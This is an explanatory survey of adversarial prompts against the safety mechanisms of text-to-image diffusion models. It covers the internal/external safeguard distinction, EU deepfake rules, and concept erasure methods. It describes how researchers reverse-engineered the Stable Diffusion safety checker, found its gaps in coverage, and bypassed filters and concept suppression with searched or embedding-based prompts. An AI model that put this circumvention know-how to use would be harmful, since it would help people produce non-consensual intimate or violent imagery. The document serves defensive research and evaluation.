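# Adversarial Prompts Against the Built-in Safety Mechanisms of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

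## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what an adversarial prompt is

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, with the prompt steering each step, until an image remains. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, which its developers released openly in 2022; most of the attack research of 2023 and 2024 used version 1.4. Developers have added safety measures to such models. Some change how the model generates pictures so that it stops depicting a chosen concept, while external filters check the prompt or the finished picture. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes, or finds by search, to make a model produce what its safety measures should prevent.

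The images of concern include sexual images of real people, violent imagery and copies of artists' styles. The most recent legislation targets the sexual images. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls on X after Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, gained picture editing in late December 2025. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to ban such deepfakes, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

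That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a provider may not market a system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. According to the law's explanatory recitals, possible safeguards include refusal training and content filters, and providers should account for foreseeable circumvention. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The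 Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the official reading of "adequate" is not yet final.

### From noise to picture

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into pictures from a training set and adjusts the model until it estimates that noise well. This estimate is called the noise prediction. A step number, $t$, sets how much noise is mixed in, from a small amount at low $t$, which leaves the picture nearly intact, to so much at the highest $t$ that the picture is almost gone.

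Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it does this work on a compressed version of the picture. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, describe the arrangement. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into a picture, so that $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)) \approx x$. Adding and removing noise in the small array takes much less computation than doing the same to every pixel. Training then minimises this quantity, the loss:

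$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt in numerical form (during training, usually the picture's caption). The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over all positions in the latent. If the true noise at one position is 0.5 and the network predicts 0.8, that position adds 0.09. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, captions, noise samples and steps. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also gives the older loss for diffusion models without text, which uses the picture itself rather than a latent and has no $c$.

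The training loss does not distinguish wanted pictures from unwanted ones, so the network learns from a violent photograph with an accurate caption in the same way as it learns from a landscape.

To make a new picture, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts with a latent of pure noise, which is determined by the seed, a number the user can set. The network predicts the noise in this latent, the program removes part of it, and the network makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner result. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent $z_0$ into the finished picture, $x' = \mathcal{D}(z_0)$. The same model gives essentially the same picture whenever the prompt, seed and settings are the same, but changing only the seed can give a very different one.

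### How the prompt steers the noise prediction

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token with an embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). A separate network, the text encoder, then turns the sequence of embeddings into a new sequence of vectors, in which the vector for each word also depends on its neighbours. For example, "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder ordinarily stays fixed while the rest of the system learns to make images.

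The text vectors enter the noise prediction through cross-attention, a type of layer that links places in the picture to words in the prompt. For each place in the latent, the layer computes a query, a vector that summarises what the latent holds there so far. For each text vector, it computes a key and a value. It compares every key with the query, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds at that place. With the prompt "a red car beside a church", the region where a car is taking shape will receive more from "red" and "car" than from "church". This is how the prompt influences the picture in Stable Diffusion, and why changing the input can be enough to change what a model depicts without changing its weights.

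Left at that, the prompt often has too weak an effect. Guidance strengthens it. At every step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one without (in practice, with an empty prompt), and the program amplifies the difference between them. Pham and colleagues give the formula as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr)$$

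where the first term is the unconditional prediction, the term with $c$ is the conditional one, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. The method needs a network that has learned to predict noise both with and without text.

A real noise prediction contains thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for each of them, so one position will do as an illustration. Suppose the unconditional prediction there is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.8, and take a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion:

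$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7$$

A scale of 0 would remove the prompt's influence and return 0.2, and a scale of 1 would return the plain conditional prediction, 0.8. At 7.5 the result is 4.7, far above both. The scale also multiplies small changes in the conditional prediction. If a change to the prompt or model lowered that prediction from 0.8 to 0.7, the guided result would fall from 4.7 to 3.95, a drop of 0.75 for a shift of 0.1.

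### What makes a prompt adversarial

The name comes from image classification, where researchers engineered inputs called "adversarial examples" to make classifiers give wrong answers. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to image generators whose developers had tried to suppress a concept such as nudity, a painter's style or a kind of object. They start with a prompt $c$ for the suppressed concept and search for a slightly different prompt $c'$ that makes the model depict it anyway. In their experiments, they create $c'$ by adding a few tokens to the front of $c$. They keep the original prompt's seed and guidance scale, so that any change in the result comes from the added tokens rather than different noise.

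An openly harmful request names the forbidden subject in plain words. Nobody has to search for the wording, and it may work on a model without safety measures. An adversarial prompt, by contrast, only makes sense in relation to a safety measure, and its wording may give a human reader no idea of the resulting picture. One input can contain both. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues keep the original request and put the adversarial part in front of it.

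Unsafe pictures also turn up by accident. Pham and colleagues ran the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a test set whose prompts need not mention nudity, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 382 of the pictures, or about 8%. Some of these prompts hint at their subject and others hardly do, but a prompt is adversarial only if someone chose or shaped it to get past a safety measure. European law now makes a similar distinction. According to the recitals of the European Union's regulation, the ban on use applies to people who set out to make the prohibited material, including those who circumvent safeguards to do so, and does not apply to accidental generation.

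### Typed text and free embeddings

In this literature, a "prompt" can be either text or a sequence of vectors fed directly to the model. Someone who types a prompt can only enter tokens from the model's vocabulary, so the model receives only the embeddings it stores for those tokens. A program that runs the model directly can feed in any vector of the right length, and nearly all such vectors correspond to no token. Chin and colleagues use the established terms "hard prompt" for one made of real tokens and "soft prompt" for one made of freely adjustable vectors. Soft prompts offer a larger space to search, and a program can improve them through small, continuous changes, but people often cannot interpret the result, and it may not work on a different model.

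Textual Inversion, a technique for personalising image models, gives an idea of how such a vector comes about. The user supplies a few pictures of, say, a particular toy, and invents a placeholder word for it, $c_*$. A program then searches for the embedding $v_*$ that makes the placeholder fit the pictures best:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

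This is the same training loss as before, except that the weights $\theta$ stay frozen and only the vector $v$ behind the placeholder changes. After the search, a prompt that contains the placeholder produces pictures of the toy. Pham and colleagues' attack uses this technique with pictures of the suppressed concept instead of the toy.

Chin and colleagues' search repeatedly replaces each free vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, so that it ends with tokens a person could type. But the nearest embedding is a different vector and may lead to a different noise prediction. Success with a free embedding is therefore evidence of what the model can still depict, but it leaves open whether any typed sentence would produce the same picture. That question matters more in practice for a public service that accepts only text.

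### What the attacker may know and change

Attacks also differ in how much of the target the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower the error, so the attacker can search for better inputs without guessing. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Chin and colleagues say that one early black-box method for text-to-image models, by Maus and colleagues, needs a lot of computation because it cannot use the separate denoising steps.

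White-box access is a realistic assumption for Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights. Many developers of suppression methods have also published the weights of their suppressed models. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has those weights, knows which suppression method the developers used, can find example pictures of the concept through an image search, and has a fair amount of computing power. The attacker may choose any input but may not alter the weights. Otherwise the exercise would be trivial, because further training on enough example pictures could restore the concept, and nobody could tell from the result whether the suppressed model had still contained it.

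The restriction makes the test clean but the attacker slightly unrealistic, because a person who has the weights and wants the forbidden pictures has simpler options, such as retraining the suppressed model or running the original one. Chin and colleagues therefore present their white-box search as a debugging tool that helps developers look for failures before other people do. The restriction has a rough parallel in the recitals of the European Union's regulation, under which providers should consider foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A typed adversarial prompt seems to fall under that phrase, while retraining a model's weights probably does not.

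Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts for which a detector finds the forbidden concept in the output. The detector is normally another machine-learning model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use one classifier for nudity, a second for other harmful subjects, and others for painting styles and objects.

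## What separates an internal safety mechanism from an external filter

An attack success rate measures how often an attack produces a forbidden image, which can happen in two ways. Either a filter let through an image that the model generated normally, or the model generated an image that its developers had modified it not to generate. These failures need different fixes, so it helps to have a clear way to tell the two kinds of safety measure apart.

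### A test with a fixed prompt and seed

To test whether a safety component is internal or external, one can generate a picture from a prompt that asks for the forbidden concept, then remove the component and generate again with the same prompt, seed and other settings. Because everything else is fixed, any clear difference must come from the component. The component is internal if the picture changes, and external if the model makes the same picture both times and only its release changes.

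Suppose the prompt asks for a nude portrait. With a filter on the finished image, the model generates the portrait, the filter classifies it as explicit, and the user gets a black square. Without the filter, the user gets that same portrait. If developers have erased nudity from the model's weights, the same seed might instead produce a clothed figure, and restoring the original weights would bring the nude back. A filter on the prompt is also external, because it blocks the prompt before the model generates an image but doesn't change how the model would depict it.

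The test has to compare the pictures the model generates, not what appears on the screen, because a filter's black square would count as a change. The prompt also has to ask for the suppressed concept. Good concept suppression leaves pictures of other things nearly unchanged, so a test with "a bowl of fruit" could make an internal mechanism look external.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of the field, makes almost the same distinction. It defines external safeguards as those that work independently of the model's parameters and architecture, and internal ones as those that modify parameters or features inside the model. This definition depends on how a measure is built, while the test depends on what the measure does to the picture, so the two classify a few measures differently.

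### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with an external filter, the safety checker, for which the developers provided no documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code what it does. Once the model has finished a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding. The embedding of a beach photograph, for example, lies near that of the word "beach". The checker compares the picture's embedding $u$ with 17 fixed vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{17}$, each of which stands for a sensitive concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

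$$\cos(u, v_i) = \frac{u \cdot v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Every concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$, and the checker blacks out the picture if $\cos(u, v_i) > \tau_i$ for at least one of the 17. If a threshold were 0.20 (an invented number), a similarity of 0.21 to that concept would be enough to black out the picture, however low the other 16 similarities were. The checker also has three "special care" vectors. When a picture lies close to one of them, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes it more likely to block the picture.

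The developers had published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for a long list of candidate words and comparing them with the published vectors. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and near-perfect ones for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts represent children. None of the concepts covers violence or gore, and violent pictures passed the checker in their trials. These included violent pictures of children, because the lower thresholds apply only to the sexual concepts.

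The checker was also unreliable at detecting sexual content. Simple wording was enough to get explicit pictures past it, and one prompt that Rando and colleagues tried succeeded about half of the time. The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden" or "a man". These rates are rough because they come from small trials done by hand. The finding about what the list covers is firmer because it comes from the code and the vectors.

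The checker is separate code that runs after the model, and the model works without it. Rando and colleagues note that Stability AI, which released the model, first gave it to researchers without the checker, and the checker came only three days before the public release. A website that hosts the model can prevent its users from removing the checker, but anyone who runs Stable Diffusion's openly released weights on their own computer can leave it out. This was a main argument for changing the model itself.

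### What an attacker has to achieve

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark from 2025, describe a complete system as a prompt checker $C_p$, a diffusion model $D$ and an image checker $C_i$. Each checker returns 1 to allow and 0 to block. An attack turns a forbidden request $p$ into an adversarial prompt $p'$, from which the model makes the picture $x' = D(p')$. In slightly shortened notation, the attack succeeds only if

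$$C_p(p') = 1,\qquad C_i(x') = 1,\qquad H(x') = 1,\qquad A(p, x') = 1$$

Here $H(x') = 1$ means that a judge (a person or another model) finds prohibited content in the picture, and $A(p, x') = 1$ means that the picture matches the original request. Without the condition on $A$, a harmful picture unrelated to the request would count as a success.

In a system that consists of the original model and filters, a plain request usually satisfies the conditions on $H$ and $A$, because the original model depicts what the request names. The conditions on $C_p$ and $C_i$ are harder to satisfy, because a filter has to misjudge the prompt or the picture while generation works normally. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, two automated attacks, search for prompts that a filter accepts and that still lead the model to the forbidden picture.

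When a suppressed model replaces the original and there are no filters, $C_p$ and $C_i$ no longer matter, and the difficulty lies in $H$ instead. The attacker has to make the model depict something its developers altered it not to depict. The prompt can be as explicit as the attacker likes, since no filter checks it. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published attacks on filters weaken the association between the prompt and the forbidden concept, while those on internal mechanisms can skip this step. The attack by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, which keeps the original request and adds tokens in front of it, would therefore usually fail against a simple keyword filter.

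When a system has both kinds of protection, a prompt must meet all the conditions at once, and meeting one can make another harder. Jin and colleagues ran several attacks on 400 forbidden requests, with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the prompt checker and an image classifier as the image checker. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the DACA attack got 57% of its prompts past both checkers, but only 8.25% of all its prompts both passed and produced a harmful picture. Most of the prompts that passed had evidently lost the forbidden content. Ring-A-Bell, an attack from the research on internal mechanisms, had the opposite problem. Fewer than 1% of its prompts passed, which Jin and colleagues attribute to random tokens that a language model detects easily. The image models in this comparison were standard releases without added concept suppression, so the results are only weak evidence of how hard it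 would be to defeat both kinds of protection together.

Internal mechanisms also give attackers different feedback than external filters do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, point out that an explicit refusal shows attackers where a filter's boundary lies, so they can keep changing a prompt until it passes. A suppressed model returns a picture every time, and the attacker has to examine it to know whether the attempt worked. However, an attacker can use a detector to examine thousands of pictures.

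### Cases that strain the definition

Some safety measures act during sampling without changing the model's weights. A negative prompt is text that names what the picture should not contain. Safety guidance, as in Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), steers each noise prediction away from a set of unsafe concepts. Both are internal because removing either one changes the picture produced from the same prompt and seed.

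Chin and colleagues nevertheless call these measures "text filters". They say the added safety text and the guidance work like a carefully controlled text filter, narrowing the range of prompts that a search can explore. In one experiment they turned the measures off while searching for adversarial prompts, then turned them on again to test the prompts they had found. With one version of their search, this raised the success rate against a strong setting of SLD from 25.67% to 40.98%. SLD had been hampering the search more than it was preventing the pictures. "Filter" is still a misleading name, because these measures never allow or block anything. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a 2026 benchmark of attacks and safety measures by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, lists negative prompts and SLD among the internal defences.

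Other components read the model's internal vectors but are still external because they change nothing inside the model. Latent Guard takes the output of the text encoder and measures how close it is to forbidden concepts. GuardT2I translates the same output into ordinary language and checks the resulting sentence, which helps with prompts that look like gibberish. Without either of them, the model would make the same picture from the same prompt, so both are external by the test. *AEIOU* (2024), a paper on a competing defence, also classifies them as external.

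*Disciplined Diffusion* combines a detector with an editor. The detector compares the prompt's embedding with whole sets of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, the system finds and edits the region of the picture most closely tied to the harmful concept, rather than blocking the prompt. The detector alone would be an external filter, but the system as a whole is internal because the editor changes the picture. When the prompt is harmless, the editor ideally does nothing, so the test would not detect the editor.

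*Patronus* (2025) includes a protective version of the decoder. Replacing it with the ordinary decoder changes the picture, so the protective decoder counts as internal under the test, even if every denoising step before it runs as usual. In that case, the forbidden content could still be present in the latent. The test is therefore not enough on its own, and it also matters at what point in the process the content disappears.

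A retrained text encoder is internal because it changes the vectors that the noise-predicting network receives for a prompt, which changes the picture even though that network keeps its weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, the text encoder is a separate network and the original is publicly available, so someone who has the model's files can put it back without any training. An internal mechanism can therefore be almost as easy to remove as the safety checker, depending on where in the model the developers put it.

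The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained their model on data from which filters had removed unsafe pictures. Such a model has no separate safety component to remove, so the test would require a second model trained on the unfiltered data. After a separate training run, even harmless prompts might give different pictures for the same seed. The literature does not classify this measure consistently. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) counts the Stable Diffusion 2.1 retraining as a filtering-based defence, while *Patronus* treats data cleaning as a separate category. For understanding attacks, it belongs with the internal mechanisms, because the filter worked on the training pictures and a user encounters only its effect on the weights.

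Concept erasure is applied to a model that has already learned the concept, whereas a model that never learned it has nothing for an adversarial prompt to recover. Rando and colleagues thought that carefully selecting the training data was likely to prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter. *Beyond the Safety Tax* is more sceptical, because retraining is expensive, harmful pictures may slip through, and the model may get worse overall.

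Filtered training data is hard to recognise from a model's output. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues gave eight open models the same risky prompts and counted a prompt as successful if a detector flagged at least one of two pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky pictures for 97.6% of the prompts for explicit pornography. PixArt did so for 20.8% of them, but for 92.8% of the prompts about weapons and conflict. Many of PixArt's pictures did not match the explicit wording, and Zhang and colleagues infer that its weights probably contain safety constraints against pornography. A lack of explicit pictures in its training data could also explain these results.

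A language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it is the hardest case to classify. One such method, POSI, trains a small language model to turn harmful prompts into safe ones. In the test, removing the rewriter changes the picture if the user's prompt is held fixed, but not if the text that reaches the image model is held fixed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* counts rewriting as external because the image model itself stays the same.

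A prompt rewriter does not quite fit either definition, since it does not allow or block requests or change how the model generates from a given text. It is better to name it separately. Someone who has the weights can skip it, just as they can skip a filter. To a user of a hosted service, it looks more like suppression, because every request returns a picture with the forbidden part missing. It also disrupts attacks that depend on exact tokens, since those tokens may never reach the text encoder.

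### Hosted products

With a hosted product, only the provider can remove a component and run the test. The 2024 survey therefore puts the safeguards of Midjourney and DALL·E 3 in a separate class, "black-box safeguards". *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) models deployed systems as having four safety components, including prompt filtering and an internal alignment that leads the model to suppress or refuse unsafe content. This is an abstraction, and a particular service may work differently.

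Providers also describe safety as a set of layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a "core safety stack" that rests on the same foundations as the one for ChatGPT Images 2.0, with added safeguards for the new risks of more capable models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) traces that stack back to ChatGPT Images 1.5. OpenAI's overview page, *Deployment safety*, also lists a card for version 2.6 and a separate one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. External filters typically include a classifier, but the stack as a whole is harder to categorize as internal or external, because the foundations shared by several versions could consist of filters, altered weights or both.

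A refusal or a harmless picture is only weak evidence of which mechanism produced it. When Chin and colleagues tried their adversarial prompts for nudity on DALL·E 3, it refused some of them and returned pictures without nudity for most of the others. The refusals suggest a check on the prompt or the generated picture. The harmless pictures could come from concept suppression, filtered training data or a rewritten prompt.

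ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, can search the web and use reasoning to develop a basic prompt into a finished image. The text that guides the image may therefore differ considerably from what the user typed, even if nobody intended the change as a safety measure. An attack success rate measured on such a service applies to the whole system and cannot be attributed to one layer.

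### The case for each kind

A provider can replace a filter quickly without changing the image model. If a new law or a new kind of abuse makes it necessary to block another category of content, the provider can retrain a small classifier or change the instructions of a language model that checks prompts. Filters are also easy to audit, because anyone with access to one can test it on labelled examples separately from the image model.

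Jin and colleagues tested filters on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful or adversarial ones. A keyword filter caught only 15.6% of the bad prompts and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini caught 84.0% with 13.8% false alarms, and the larger GPT-4o caught 90.8% but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. GPT-4o did much better on finished images, catching 86.4% with 2.9% false alarms. With these figures, a provider can choose a filter for prompts and one for images, knowing the error rate of each.

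The usual complaint against filters is that they block harmless images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the false alarm rate reached 99%. That must be an extreme case, since none of the seven image checkers for which Jin and colleagues give results exceeded 6.4%. A false alarm also deprives the user of only one image, and the filter does not alter the images it lets through.

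Concept suppression can affect every picture a model makes. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues applied nine internal defences to Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE, a concept erasure method, lowered the share of successful prompts from 97.6% to 19.0% for pornography and from 74.2% to 1.1% for violence. But the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 30.97 to 25.08. TRCE, another erasure method, lowered the share for pornography to 3.2% and kept the CLIP score at 30.48. However, 40.1% of prompts for illegal activities still succeeded with TRCE, compared with 15.3% with MACE. Damage to ordinary pictures can therefore be avoided to some extent, but none of the nine methods was best on every measure.

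Suppression built into the weights is present in every downloaded copy, whoever runs it and whatever other software they use, and there is no separate checker to delete. Negative prompts and safety guidance lack this advantage because the person running the model can leave them out. If someone finds an adversarial prompt that defeats the suppression, however, the developers can publish a corrected model but cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

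## How concept suppression changes what the model generates

Concept suppression changes the noise prediction for prompts that ask for an unwanted concept, so that the steps from noise to picture end in a different picture. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a general formula for methods that retrain the model. In the notation of the earlier formulas, it is

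$$\min_{\theta}\;\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{erase}}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_{\text{target}}, t)\right\|_2^2$$

The suppressed model starts as a copy of the original. Training adjusts the copy's weights $\theta$, while the original's weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed. The text $c_{\text{erase}}$ represents the unwanted concept, for example "Van Gogh", and $c_{\text{target}}$ represents its replacement, for example "artist". After training, the suppressed model should respond to "Van Gogh" as the original responds to "artist". The developer must choose which weights to change, which texts represent the concept, and what should replace it.

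Surveys group the methods in different ways. Kim and Qi distinguish among fine-tuning, which changes the weights gradually; closed-form editing, which computes the new weights in a single calculation; and interventions during sampling. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also consider whether a method needs only the concept's name or pictures too. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, look at which part of the model a method changes.

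These groupings mix internal mechanisms with external filters. Kim and Qi list GuardT2I, which only checks prompts, among the interventions during sampling. Chen and colleagues put Safe Latent Diffusion in the same class as the Stable Diffusion safety checker, although Safe Latent Diffusion changes the image and the checker only blocks it.

### Guidance during sampling

Negative prompts need no training. Guidance normally amplifies the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for an empty text. With a negative prompt $S$, the program uses $S$ in place of the empty text:

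$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S, t)\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, the prediction at one position was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and a guidance scale of 7.5 gave 4.7. If the prediction with the negative prompt is 0.7 there, the result is only $0.7 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 1.45$, because guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which is now 0.1 instead of 0.6.

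Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, object that negative prompts offer little control over how much of the picture changes. If a provider uses the negative prompt for safety, users also lose it as a tool for their own purposes. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) therefore keeps the empty text and adds a third noise prediction for an unsafe concept $S$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \gamma\bigr), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr)$$

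The term $\gamma$ pushes the picture away from $S$, and the weight $\mu$ decides where. To find $\mu$ at a given position, the program subtracts the unsafe concept's prediction from the prompt's prediction. If the difference is at or above a threshold $\lambda$, then $\mu$ is 0 and SLD changes nothing there. Below the threshold, $\mu$ is the size of the difference times a scale $s_S$, up to a maximum of 1. (The published formula has "max" where the surrounding text describes this upper limit.)

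If the prediction for the unsafe concept is 0.9 at the example position, the difference is $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$. This is below the medium setting's threshold of 0.01, and the scale of 1,000 brings $\mu$ to its limit of 1. Then $\gamma = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and the guided result is $0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.6 - 0.7) = -0.55$ instead of 4.7. If the prediction for the unsafe concept were 0.3, the difference would be 0.5, and the medium setting would leave the result at 4.7. The maximum setting, with a threshold of 1.0, would still lower it to 3.95.

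The unsafe concept is written as a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity" and "drug use". Schramowski and colleagues drew on the content policies of services such as DALL-E for the list, and a developer can add or remove terms. During a warm-up period, the method leaves the first steps unguided so that the picture's composition can form. A momentum term strengthens the correction where it keeps pointing in the same direction.

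Schramowski and colleagues compared four settings by generating ten pictures for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a picture as inappropriate if it was flagged by either NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, or Q16, which detects a wide range of offensive content.

| Method | Warm-up steps | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
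| No suppression | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% |
| SLD weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| SLD medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| SLD strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| SLD maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts work less well than SLD, but their figures support this only for SLD's strong and maximum settings. At the maximum setting, the detectors flagged 9% of pictures, which is about equal to their false alarm rate, so many of those pictures may have been harmless. For prompts that led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, and the stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress.

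The effect on ordinary pictures is less clear. FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), rose from 14.43 without SLD to 18.76 at its maximum setting. In a user study, however, about 63% of judgements rated the SLD picture as equal to or better than the original.

SLD works only because the model has learned what the unsafe concept looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe material from the training data. But this also means the unsafe knowledge stays in the weights.

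### Training the correction into the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses a similar correction as a training target, so that the model no longer needs special guidance during sampling. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the aim of making a picture $x$ less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

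$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule lets them replace $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. They then take the gradient of the logarithm, which shows how a small change to the picture would change its probability:

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr)$$

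A diffusion model's noise predictions correspond to these gradients, up to a factor that depends on the step. Substituting them gives the target for the new model's prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\bigr]$$

The new prediction for the concept should equal the original unconditional prediction minus $\eta$ times the change that adding the concept's name originally made to that prediction.

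Training needs no photographs. The model being trained partly denoises a random latent, with the concept's name as the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two predictions for this latent, one with the name and one without. The program combines them into a target and adjusts the new model's weights to bring its prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. To erase nudity, they used the prompt "nudity".

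For the example position with $\eta = 1$, the target is

$$0.2 - 1 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$$

If the new model learns this target exactly and its unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, guidance gives

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.4 - 0.2) = -4.3$$

The original guided result was 4.7, which is 4.5 above the unconditional prediction. After suppression, the concept's name moves the result 4.5 below that prediction. With $\eta = 3$, the target would be $-1.6$ and the guided result $-13.3$.

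Higher values of $\eta$ remove more of the unwanted concept but do more damage to pictures of other things. In tests on nudity, $\eta = 1$ erased 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. The figures were 88% and 14% with $\eta = 3$, and 92% and 34% with $\eta = 10$.

ESD has two main variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoising network. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for an artist's style, where the effect should depend on whether the prompt names the artist. They recommend ESD-u for nudity because it changes the network's other layers, which help produce a concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Their results on I2P's sexual category support this choice. With $\eta = 3$, detectors flagged 23% of pictures after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, compared with 35% from the original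 model.

Across all of I2P, ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, still produced 417. The baseline of 796 is about twice the 382 that Pham and colleagues counted for the same original model and prompts. The detector's settings may explain the difference, and percentage reductions are safer to compare between papers than raw counts.

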